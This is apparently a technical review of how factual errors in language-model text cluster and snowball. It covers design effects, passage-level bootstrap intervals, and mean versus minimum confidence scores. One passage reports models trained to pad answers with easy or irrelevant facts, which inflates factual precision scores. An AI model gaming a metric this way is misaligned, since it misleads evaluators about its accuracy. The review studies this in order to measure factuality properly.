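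Repeated claims increase the count without adding information. Suppose a splitter produces two exact copies of each of 20 independent claims. The 40 labels have the same factual precision as the original 20, and that precision varies just as much from passage to passage. The average correlation over all pairs of labels is only 0.026, because most pairs are still unrelated, yet the 40 labels carry only as much information as 20 independent ones.

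In ordinary text, overlap between claims seems to affect their number much more than their average precision. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, split biographies written by 12 language models into an average of 43.5 claims each. Core, a filter Jiang and colleagues designed to remove repeated and trivial claims, cut that to 24.0 but lowered average precision only from 33.0% to 32.3%.

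The filter uses a second model to estimate which claims imply which others. It then selects the set with the greatest total weight among those in which no claim implies another. The weight of a claim $c$ is $-\log P(c\mid H)$, where $H$ is a list of statements that hold for almost any subject of that kind, such as "this is a person". Surprising claims weigh more than obvious ones. Because of these weights, the filter keeps a compound claim instead of its two parts if the compound is less probable than the product of the parts' probabilities. If a model writes that a coin landed both heads and tails, scoring the two claims separately would give 50%, because one of them must be right. The compound is impossible, so the filter keeps it and the score is 0.

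Filtering matters most when training encourages a model to pad its answers. Jiang and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral-7B, to repeat easy facts, which raised its precision on biographies from 54.0% to 78.0%. With the filter, the same training lowered precision from 49.6% to 21.9%. Training can also encourage padding by accident. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced five methods for training models to make fewer factual errors. One method rewarded any claim that the evidence supported, relevant or not, and 36% of the biographies from the resulting model contained irrelevant claims.

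The 24 claims that remain after removing duplicates are still dependent because they all concern one person. Splitting a passage into claims can also add dependence when the system rewrites the claims so that they make sense alone. In one of Wanner and colleagues' examples, two claims about Liam Neeson's career both gain the phrase "the actor from Northern Ireland". An error in such a phrase could make several otherwise true claims false.

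### True claims about the wrong person

Claims without such a description carry a different risk, which is that they may describe different people with the same name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 shared names and had models write a biography for each from retrieved Wikipedia text. One biography of Dick Hanley combined a swimmer's birth year (1936) with the death year (1970) of a namesake in American football. The man it describes never existed, but its factual precision is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

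No passage score computed from these labels can detect the error. Each label records whether a claim is true of some Dick Hanley, but a reader takes the passage to describe one man. An accurate biography and a blend of two lives can both have every label equal to 1, so the average, the minimum and even a perfect joint model of the labels would treat them alike.

Chiang and Lee therefore change the labelling. Their procedure groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and checks the whole group against that page alone. Human annotators used both the original and the new labelling on 100 biographies from each of three models.

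| Model | Precision, claims checked separately | Precision, claims checked against one person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu when annotators checked claims separately, but lower when all the claims had to be true of the same person. Llama was better at copying sentences from the sources, but Tulu was better at keeping facts about different people separate.

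The new labels depend on which page the procedure selects. If it selects the swimmer's page, Hanley's birth year is labeled true and his death year false. If it selects the other page, those labels are reversed. Because the procedure chooses the page that fits best, a biography that blends several people still gets partial credit. A biography of John Hemming mixed details of three men and scored 71%. That score may help an editor decide how much to rewrite, but a lawyer would have to reject the text.

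Checking claims against one person also cannot catch a false connection between true claims. In Chiang and Lee's example, a sentence states that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are correct, but the causal link is false. A splitter would have to extract that link as a separate claim to catch the error.

The risk of confusing two subjects with the same name is greater for obscure subjects, on which models are already less reliable. Braslavski and colleagues found that shared names become more common as subjects become less popular. English Wikipedia, for example, lists eight rivers named Colorado River.

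A model can also get a person's identity wrong without mixing two people. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that mistook a historical figure's profession and then invented a whole biography to match. The model wrote very similar biographies when resampled, so scoring claims by their agreement across samples would give many false claims high confidence at once. Its answers were inconsistent when it was asked about the profession separately.

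### When one judge labels every claim

In most evaluations, a single automatic judge, usually another language model, labels all the claims in a passage. If the judge uses a page about the wrong person, it may reject every claim in an accurate biography. The labels would then look the same as those for a biography written by a model with no information about the subject.

A correlation computed from automatic labels can be too high or too low. Suppose a model gets 90% of claims right, with independent errors, but the judge wrongly rejects every claim in 5% of passages. Measured precision is then 85.5%, and the measured $\rho$ is 0.31 instead of 0. Scattered errors by the judge lower the measured $\rho$. If the true precision is 90% and the true $\rho$ is 0.2, a judge that flips one label in ten at random reduces the measured $\rho$ to 0.08.

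Missing evidence can also affect all of a passage's labels together. In *LLMpedia* (2026), language models wrote about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Fact-checking found 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims true and 1.2% false, and could not verify 30.5%. Among subjects without a Wikipedia page, 28.2% had no usable web evidence. If an evaluation counts unverifiable claims as errors, every claim about such a subject is marked wrong, even if it is true.

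Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of judge and the choice of evidence source each changed average scores more than any of the five training methods did. This doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes cluster within passages, and there seem to be no published measurements of that. An evaluator could measure this by having people recheck every claim in a random sample of passages and then computing $\rho$ for the judge's mistakes.

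Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, warn that errors in a judge's labels can distort comparisons of confidence methods when the labels and a method share the same biases. For example, a judge may accept a common misconception to which the method also gives high confidence, making the method look better than it is. They avoid judges by setting tasks with only one correct answer, such as multiplying matrices. This removes the problem, but it excludes most of what people ask for in a biography or a medical explanation.

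### How much evidence thousands of claims contain

Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent claims that would be equally informative. For $N$ claims in passages of $n$ claims each, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends the same correction for safety tests with related prompts. A test set might contain 200 passages with 30 claims each, where 80% of the claims are true.

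| $\rho$ | Design effect | Effective number of claims | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6,000 | ±1.0 |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 2,449 | ±1.6 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 882 | ±2.6 |
| 0.4 | 12.6 | 476 | ±3.6 |

Adding passages provides far more information than lengthening them. At $\rho=0.2$, doubling the length of each passage to 60 claims raises the effective number only from 882 to 938, while doubling the number of passages raises it to 1,765. An evaluator with a fixed budget for checking claims should therefore usually sample more passages and check fewer claims in each.

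*The Granularity Gap* (2026) works through an example from a study of how readily Google's Gemini models agree with users. The study collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set carried only about as much information as 1,716 independent responses, and the reported confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The same arithmetic applies to claims in the same passage.

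Evaluators can obtain suitable intervals without estimating $\rho$ by using a bootstrap that resamples whole passages. Given 200 passages, they draw 200 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then recompute the score from all the claims in the drawn passages. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Drawing individual claims instead would treat the claims as independent. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) compared the two approaches on simulated survey answers and found that resampling whole groups of answers to the same prompt made the median interval 2.27 times wider.

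The evaluator does not need to also redraw claims within the selected passages. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) advises against this when estimating a correlation, because the same observation can then appear twice in one group and make the group look more uniform than it is. If the test set contains several passages about each subject, the evaluator should resample subjects, since all the passages about Maren depend on what the model knows about her.

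Sometimes only the overall percentage remains, without the individual labels. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had only the percentage for 670 responses to 52 prompts, and computed the interval as if there were 52 observations. The equivalent for claims is to use the number of passages as the sample size, which generally gives an interval that is too wide.

To compare two models, an evaluator can give both the same subjects, compute the difference in score for each subject, and resample the subjects. The differences may still be correlated within broader topics. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* examined neighbouring pairs among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subject categories. After correcting for correlation within categories, it found that the test was too small to separate the models in five or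 six of the nine pairs.

Variation between subjects can also make a confidence method look better than it is. A common measure of such methods is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose half of the claims come from easy passages, where 95% are true, and half from hard ones, where 50% are true. A method that gives every claim in an easy passage 0.95 and every claim in a hard one 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.78 over the whole collection. Within any one passage its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance, so it would not help an editor find the false claims there. For this reason, Amit and colleagues distinguish AUROC over a whole collection from AUROC within a passage.

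Resampling passages doesn't account for errors made by the judge that labelled them all. If the judge is too lenient everywhere, every resampled score will be too high by a similar amount, and the interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong value. For example, Chakrabarti's intervals come from resampling whole responses, but one Claude-based verifier labelled the claims, and any systematic errors it made would remain in the results. Relabelling a sample of passages with a different judge and different sources would reveal part of this uncertainty, though both judges could still make the same mistakes.

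## How an early error changes later claims

Labels alone are rarely enough to tell whether an early error caused a later one (snowballing) or both had a shared cause. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers ask the model about the later claim separately or change the text before it.

### Justifying a wrong answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set was about whether a number was prime, and every number was. The second was about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. Each question in the third set gave a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, and the task was to say whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. Over 95% of the answers began with "Yes"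 or "No", before any reasoning. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17% correctly.

Every wrong answer came with a justification. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said it wasn't and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685. Zhang and colleagues then opened a new session and asked the same model about the false claim alone, such as whether 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. If a model rejects a claim when asked about it separately, it probably didn't make the claim out of ignorance. However, these rates cover only false claims, so a model that tended to answer "no" to any question would also do well.

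If the model answers one of these questions wrongly, it has no truthful way to justify the answer. A prime number has no factors other than 1 and itself, so any justification for calling it composite must be false. The answer and its justification overlap logically, as the two claims about Maren's medal do. If the model instead gets the city of her doctorate wrong, most of what follows could still be true. Zhang and colleagues also expected snowballing in open-ended text but did not test it there.

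Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the wrong answers. The models made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates fell to 10% or less for prime numbers and 30% or less for flights. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly, about 95% of its wrong answers contained a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less likely tokens more frequent, made little difference.

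### Errors that follow errors

Chakrabarti looked for the effect in long answers to general-knowledge prompts, using four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The relative risk in the table is the error rate after a false claim divided by the error rate after a true one. Mixed passages contain at least one true claim and at least one false claim.

| Model | All passages: errors after a true claim | After a false claim | Relative risk | Mixed passages: errors after a true claim | After a false claim | Relative risk |
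|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 95% | 1.28 | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44% | 84% | 1.93 | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 75% | 2.25 | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 65% | 2.85 | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Each relative risk is based on thousands of neighbouring pairs of claims, and all the confidence intervals exclude 1, so errors do tend to follow errors. Chakrabarti also concludes that this tendency grows with model size, but that depends on how it is measured. From 1.7B upwards, the difference between the error rates after a false claim and after a true one stays at 40 to 42 percentage points in all passages and 20 or 21 in mixed ones. The relative risk, which divides the first rate by the second, grows because larger models make fewer errors after a true claim. For the smallest model it could not have exceeded 1.35, since 74% of the claims that followed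 a true one were false.

Counting true claims instead of false ones reverses the trend above 1.7B. In mixed passages, a true claim is 1.6 times as likely after a true claim as after a false one for the 1.7B model, but 1.4 times as likely for the 8B model. Chakrabarti repeated the original measurement on 32 prompts with the model always choosing its most likely token. The relative risks for five model sizes up to 14B were 1.43, 2.05, 2.14, 1.66 and 1.79, which are all above 1 but don't rise steadily with size.

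Even among mixed passages, some subjects are harder than others, and that alone could produce such ratios. Suppose that no error influences any other, and that half of the mixed passages have an error rate of 15% and the other half 59%. A false claim is more likely to come from the harder half, so the next claim in the same passage is also more likely to be false. If the passages are long, the error rate is 50% after a false claim and 29% after a true one, which matches the figures for Qwen3-8B.

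Restricting the sample to mixed passages can also lower the ratio, because it discards passages whose claims are all true or all false, where neighbouring claims always agree. If a model made eight claims per passage, each with an independent 30% chance of being false, the relative risk within mixed passages would be 0.92 instead of 1. Overlap between claims from one sentence raises the ratio, because a wrong award and its wrong date count as two errors in a row. The ratio of 1.71 could therefore underestimate or overestimate the influence of one claim on the next.

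### Error rates at the start and end of a passage

Chakrabarti also fitted a curve to the error rate from the first claim of a passage to the last. On biographies, the rate rose by 230% over a passage for Qwen3-32B and by 6% for Qwen3-1.7B. That 39-fold difference is the main support for the paper's claim that bigger models are less reliable. But the percentages are relative to the starting rate. At the start of a passage, 90% of the 1.7B model's claims are already false, so its rate cannot rise by more than about 11%.

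The error rate at the end of a typical passage is the starting rate multiplied by one plus the relative rise. The third set of prompts in the table covers subjects from real conversations with chatbots.

| Model | General-knowledge prompts, start to end | Biographies, start to end | Subjects from chat logs, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% to 72% | 97% to 99% | 89% to 92% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38% to 57% | 90% to 95% | 66% to 88% |
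| Qwen3-4B | 27% to 49% | 67% to 92% | 59% to 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% to 42% | 42% to 69% | 50% to 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% to 34% | 16% to 36% | 54% to 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% to 28% | 14% to 45% | 45% to 85% |

On general-knowledge prompts, every increase in size lowers the error rate at both the start and the end of a passage. The other two columns are less regular, and in both the 32B model has a higher error rate at the end than the 14B model. The estimates are uncertain, and the interval for the 230% rise runs from about 150% to 309%. The same calculation gives a similar result for Chakrabarti's other two families, OLMo and Llama. In all three families and on all three sets of prompts, the largest model makes fewer errors at the end of a passage than the smallest. Larger models lose a greater proportion of their initial advantage as a passage goes on, but a reader is usually still better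 off with the larger model.

Log-odds are a fairer scale for comparing the declines because they have no ceiling. On that scale, the decline on general-knowledge prompts is 0.40 for the smallest model and 1.00 for the 4B model. Above 4B, the decline no longer grows consistently with model size, measuring 0.98, 0.81 and 1.14 for the three larger models.

The error rate could rise without snowballing, since the last claims in a passage may be harder. The rise also explains little of the correlation between errors in neighbouring claims. Neighbouring claims have similar positions and so similar error rates, but for Qwen3-8B the rise from 21% to 42% would produce a correlation of only about 0.02. The error rates after true and false claims in its mixed passages imply a correlation of 0.21.

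### Guidance from a stronger model

To get from association to cause, Chakrabarti intervened while the models were writing. A larger model of the same family computed its own probabilities for each next token. For a candidate token $x$, the disagreement between the two models is

$$\delta(x)=\log p_{\text{small}}(x)-\log p_{\text{large}}(x),$$

which is positive if the smaller model favours the token more than the larger one does. The intervention began wherever the smaller model gave unusually little probability to the larger model's preferred token. For two tokens, it then reduced the probability of candidates whose $\delta$ was far from the average in either direction, while keeping the average itself fixed. The intention was to reduce the spread of the disagreement without simply moving the smaller model towards the larger one.

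Errors in the rest of the passage fell by 35% to 74% in six models. The share of unsupported claims dropped from 35% to 13% for Qwen3-8B and from 61% to 39% for OLMo-3-7B. The passages stayed the same length and contained nearly as many claims, so the models did not improve their scores by writing less. Widening the spread instead of narrowing it did not help in the Qwen and OLMo models, which supports Chakrabarti's view that the spread matters.

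The size of the effect is less certain than the percentages make it look. Four of the six models contributed only 20 to 23 passages each, and Chakrabarti selected the best setting for each model after seeing the results. He describes these results as an upper limit, because an ordinary user has no stronger model to provide the guidance.

The experiment is also weaker evidence for snowballing than for the value of guidance. The procedure adjusted 16 to 48 tokens in a passage of about 256, so it could have prevented a late error directly rather than by removing an earlier one. The larger model's probabilities also determined which tokens became less likely, so some of its knowledge could have influenced the passage even though the average disagreement stayed fixed.

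A narrower version changed only the words between a false claim and the next claim. Chakrabarti applied it where the unguided model had made two false claims in a row, and the second claim became true in 21% to 60% of cases. But he chose these cases because the second claim was false, so some would have become true on a fresh attempt without guidance. Qwen3-8B follows a false claim with a true one about half the time in mixed passages, and with guidance the share was 33% to 39%. The selected subjects may have been harder than average, which would lower that share. A comparison with random adjustments of the same size would show how much the guidance contributed.

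### Editing the text a model has written

A more direct test changes only the earlier claims. Amit and colleagues ran this test on SALT, their benchmark of tasks with exact answers. The tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting what a program will print, and deducing which statements are true. Together they contain about 55,000 units, such as one number in a matrix.

Across more than 50 models, accuracy declined as the output went on, and it was closely related to the accuracy of the preceding output. When 15% of the preceding units were wrong, only about half of the following ones were right. The relationship was weaker for predicting program output and stronger for the Kronecker product, a matrix operation that repeats many small multiplications. It appeared with or without a request for step-by-step reasoning, both in models trained to reason and in ordinary ones.

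These figures combine strong and weak models and easy and hard problems, so differences in model strength and problem difficulty must account for part of the relationship. The scoring may account for another part. Amit and colleagues compare outputs with the correct answer position by position. If a model skips one item in a long sequence, every later item moves by one place and most of them count as wrong, even if the model makes no further mistake. They also tried realigning the sequences before scoring, which changed the results on some tasks.

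Amit and colleagues used a simple translation of DNA in which A becomes T, C becomes G, and vice versa. Each correct output letter depends on only one input letter, so changing an earlier output letter does not change the correct answer for a later one. They took a model's own output up to some position and replaced correct letters with wrong ones, or wrong letters with correct ones. The model then wrote the next letter again, and they compared it with the letter the model had written after the unedited output. The analysis covers about 51,000 trials.

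Earlier errors made later ones more likely. When the share of correct letters in the whole prefix rose by 10 percentage points, the chance that the next letter was right rose by about 3.7 points. The same increase among the last ten letters raised it by a further 1.9 points. Amit and colleagues conclude that the overall correctness of the prefix has about twice the effect of recent correctness.

However, in a prefix of 60 letters, a change of 10 percentage points means six letters in the whole prefix but only one among the last ten. Going by these averages, a single recent error does about four times as much damage as a single distant one. The overall share has the larger coefficient because it covers many more letters.

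Averaged over the range of edits, corrupting correct letters lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 21 percentage points, while repairing wrong ones raised it by only 8. One possible reason is that a model's own errors cluster where it tracks its position in the sequence incorrectly, and replacing the wrong letters doesn't correct this.

Accuracy also fell as more letters preceded the next one, even with the correctness of those earlier letters held constant. About 95% of that decline had occurred by 67 letters, with a margin of error from 54 to 72. Amit and colleagues did not vary length experimentally, so this is an association, but it suggests that accuracy does not keep falling indefinitely as length increases.

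Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar influence in repeated addition. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. In each turn of the conversation, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so any further decline in accuracy had to come from new mistakes.

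They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history had no errors, so length alone lowered accuracy. Adding errors lowered it further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so greater size largely removed the effect of length. However, these models also became less accurate as the share of errors grew.

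### From exact tasks to prose

Both experiments show that a model's past errors can cause new ones, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a biography. In adding numbers or translating letters, the model repeats one operation, and its earlier outputs serve as examples of how to do it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect is related to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In a biography, a wrong date of birth provides no such pattern for naming a university. The DNA experiment also inserted random errors, whereas a model's natural errors are usually plausible.

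In a biography, errors are more likely to spread between related facts, such as Maren's doctorate and her meeting with Orth. An early error in prose may therefore have a small effect on later claims on average, but a strong effect on the few that are related to it.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the average effect of an early error by falsifying the first sentence in biographies of 183 people written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. GPT-4o then continued from either the original or the false sentence.

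| Part of the biography | Precision with original opening | Precision with false opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The false opening had almost no effect on what followed. If the relationship from the DNA task held here, one wrong claim at the start of a 60-claim biography would lower the accuracy of the rest by about 3 percentage points on average. The wrong claim's share of the preceding text would be large at first and small later. A drop of that size would probably show in 183 biographies, although Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison.

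The result does not rule out a stronger effect on related claims, because little in an actor's biography depends on his exact date of birth. Even if every false opening had caused an error in one related claim among the 60 that followed, precision would have fallen by only 1.7 percentage points. A stricter test would falsify a fact that other claims depend on, such as where someone earned a doctorate, and compare the accuracy of related and unrelated claims.

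Zhao and colleagues also computed the correlation between errors at different distances within a passage, which was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero beyond that. Their formula subtracts each passage's own error rate, which removes most of the effect of easy and hard subjects. Without that subtraction, the corresponding figure for Qwen3-8B in Chakrabarti's labels is 0.42 in all passages and 0.21 in mixed ones. The models and checkers differ, but the decrease from 0.42 to 0.21 to about 0.1 is what one would expect if shared causes produce much of the raw correlation.

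The correlation of 0.1 may be too low, because errors by the automatic checker lower the measured correlation. The checker agreed with the majority of human annotators on 89% of 786 test claims. The correlation could also be too high as a measure of snowballing, since neighbouring claims from the same sentence often overlap.

None of these studies planted errors in the prose of a frontier model released in 2026. Amit and colleagues tested newer models than the other studies did, including GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025, but only on tasks with exact answers. The only errors planted in factual prose were in the GPT-4o biographies.

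### Running out of known facts

If early errors have so little effect in GPT-4o's biographies, something else must make the longer ones less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues varied only the requested length, precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 other topics, such as viruses, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

The length of the preceding text does not seem to be responsible. Zhao and colleagues asked for a section on a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. As the first section grew from 100 to about 400 words, the precision of the second fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section covered personal life instead, the precision of the second rose slightly, from 92.5% to 92.8%. Amit and colleagues found a much larger effect of length, but their task required keeping track of a position in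 a long string of letters, which is probably harder than continuing a biography.

Zhao and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model runs out of facts it knows well and has to add less certain details. To test this, they compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, and combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic at a time and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%.

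The comparison supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others. A false claim can also affect more related claims in one 400-word account of someone's childhood than in two shorter accounts. This is less likely to be the main cause, because the correlation is weak beyond neighbouring claims. The checker may also contribute, because it counts a claim as an error if it finds no support, and evidence for obscure details is harder to find.

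Running out of facts lowers the marginal probability that later claims are true, and a confidence method could allow for this when scoring a passage without knowing whether the earlier claims were true. With snowballing, however, the later claims in two biographies of equal length have different chances of being true, depending on whether an error came before them.

### Recovery after an error

After an error, the rest of a passage usually still contains true claims. In mixed passages, Qwen3-8B's next claim after a false one was true half the time, and GPT-4o continued almost as accurately after a false opening as after a true one. Neither model had to correct anything to do this. The false claim stayed in the text, and the later true claims were about other matters.

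Actual correction seems to be rarer. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 acknowledged an earlier mistake in only a limited number of cases, and they suggest training models on examples where a wrong solution is followed by an admission of the error and the right solution. In the addition task, telling models to check their answers reduced the influence of past errors but did not remove it. Deleting the earlier answers from the conversation worked better. That is possible when each turn can stand alone, but a model writing a biography needs the earlier sentences to avoid repeating or contradicting them.

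Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the same task. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. The models worked out each turn afresh, and their written reasoning did not refer to their previous answers. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct results instead of likely continuations, or because the conversation did not retain the reasoning from earlier turns.

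Amit and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning models' later accuracy fell with earlier errors much as it did in other models. Part of that relationship must reflect the difficulty of the problems, since it comes from unedited outputs. The tasks also differ, because the model reasons before every answer in the addition task, but in SALT it reasons first and then writes the whole output. Writing a biography is usually closer to SALT. The model might catch the false doctorate while reasoning in advance, but if the error first appears in the final text of Maren's biography, the model has no chance to reconsider before it writes about Orth.

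## Averages, minimums and products as passage scores

The usual passage scores combine the claim confidences by a simple rule, such as taking the average, without accounting for why errors occur together. The rules differ greatly in how much one doubtful claim or the length of the passage changes the score, and they don't all estimate the same thing.

### Six rules applied to one list

The confidences for the Maren biography were 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.

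| Rule | Formula | Score | What the score can stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ | 0.65 | Expected factual precision |
| Minimum | $\min_i p_i$ | 0.20 | Upper limit on the all-correct probability |
| Product | $\prod_i p_i$ | 0.012 | All-correct probability, if the claims are independent |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_i p_i\right)^{1/n}$ | 0.58 | The product with the effect of length removed |
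| Rank-weighted mean | $\frac{2}{n(n+1)}\sum_r (n+1-r)\,p_{(r)}$ | 0.52 | A compromise between mean and minimum |
| Mean after removal | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p_i>\tau}p_i$ | 0.78 | Expected factual precision of the $m$ claims that remain |

In the rank-weighted mean, $p_{(r)}$ is the $r$-th lowest confidence. The weights here are 8 for the lowest confidence, 7 for the next and so on down to 1, but any weights that favour low confidences would work. In the last row, $\tau$ is a threshold of one third, which removes the two claims with confidences of 0.3 and 0.2.

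If each confidence is the correct marginal probability that its claim is true, the mean confidence equals the passage's expected factual precision, even when the claims depend on one another. Multiplying one minus the mean by $n$, the number of claims, gives the expected number of errors.

The product is the probability that every claim is correct only if the claims are independent, and a shared cause usually makes it too low. The geometric mean is the confidence each claim would need, if all were equal, to give the same product. It ranks passages with the same number of claims exactly as the product does, although the two scores can look very different. For Maren's biography, the geometric mean is 0.58 and the product is 0.012. When confidence is a simple count of supporting answers, a single claim that none of the further answers supports has confidence 0, which makes both the product and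 the geometric mean 0.

The minimum equals the all-correct probability only if all the other claims are true whenever the least likely one is. In the biography of Maren, the least likely claim is that she received the medal in 1938. If that claim is true, she certainly received the medal, but she may not have grown up in Linz.

The minimum is also sensitive to chance. Suppose a passage has 20 claims, the system draws ten further answers, and each answer supports any given claim with probability 0.9. Most confidences will be close to 0.9, but at least one is likely to be well below it. If the counts of supporting answers for different claims are independent, the minimum is 0.7 or lower in about 77% of such passages, even though no claim is weaker than the others.

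For a biography of 40 claims with the same mix of confidences as Maren's, the mean, the geometric mean and the mean after removal would all stay the same. The rank-weighted mean would fall only from 0.52 to 0.51, while the product would fall from 0.012 to about 0.0000000003. The minimum would still be 0.2, but longer passages generally have lower minimums because they have more chances to include a doubtful claim. If each confidence were a random draw from Maren's eight, the minimum would be 0.2 in 41% of passages of four claims and 99.5% of passages of 40 claims.

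### Removing the doubtful claims first

The mean score after claims are removed describes a different text from the one the model wrote. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, collect claims from several answers to the same prompt, drop those with low confidence, and have a language model turn the rest into one text. Raising the confidence threshold leaves fewer but more reliable claims. With suitable labelled data, the threshold can also be chosen to guarantee a stated error rate.

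Bouchard and colleagues tested removing low-confidence claims on five models and found large gains in accuracy. Removing the half of the claims with the lowest confidence scores from Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies raised the share of true claims from 72% to about 90%.

Removing the claims below the confidence threshold also raises the passage score, but it would do so even if the confidences were worthless, because removing the lowest values from a list always raises its average. The new average matches the precision of the remaining claims only if the confidences above the threshold are calibrated. Being right on average over the whole passage isn't enough, because confidences that are too low may have been offsetting others that are too high.

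*Long-Text Uncertainty Quantification*, CVS Health's documentation for the software that accompanies the comparison, gives a worked example of how removing low-scoring claims changes a passage's mean score. GPT-4o wrote a biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand, and the software scored 22 claims. The scores had a mean of 0.38, a geometric mean of 0.18, a minimum of 0.01 and a product below 10⁻¹⁵. The software then removed the 13 claims that scored below one third, and the mean of the other nine was 0.79.

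One of the removed claims, with a confidence of 0.02, was that King Vajiralongkorn came to the throne shortly before December 2016. The claim was correct, since his reign officially began that October. Its confidence was probably low because the other biographies of his wife didn't mention the date, but that omission is only weak evidence that the date is wrong.

Rebuilding the text also added two unscored statements, which the score of 0.79 does not cover. The new version says that the queen's military career helped make her queen, which was not in any of the 22 claims. It also calls her military service "dedicated", although the software had just removed a claim about her dedication to that service, which had a confidence of 0.04.

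Since the rule applies to each claim separately, it can also keep claims that no longer belong in the passage. In the Maren biography, it removes her meeting with Orth but keeps the claim that Orth was a physicist. It also keeps the false claim about her doctorate, at 0.8.

### How the rules compare on real passages

Bouchard and colleagues also compared the rules as passage scores, using 500 prompts for biographies and 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each passage, they averaged the claim confidences to get a score and the true-or-false labels to get the precision. They then computed the correlation between the two averages across all passages. A correlation of 1 means that precision rises with the score along a straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. The table shows the highest correlation for each model among about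 30 ways of computing confidence.

| Model | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.70 | 0.48 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in precision that the score accounts for, which is between 36% and 55% for biographies and between 14% and 38% for the other questions. All the figures come from averaged claim confidences except the 0.62 for GPT-4o-mini, which comes from comparing whole answers. The best average of claim confidences for that model had a correlation of 0.61.

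They then replaced the mean with three other rules, but did not test the product. Using the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The geometric mean and a rank-weighted mean came close to the ordinary mean and beat it in about a fifth of the combinations of model and confidence method, but the ordinary mean did best overall.

### Why the mean's success doesn't make dependence harmless

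The comparison favours the mean because the target, factual precision, is itself a mean, while the minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring claim. A passage with 29 solid claims and one invented one has high precision and a low minimum. That low score is appropriate for a lawyer, but it weakens the minimum's correlation with precision. Bouchard and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum may still be preferable in high-risk uses, where flagging any unsupported claim matters more than estimating the average.

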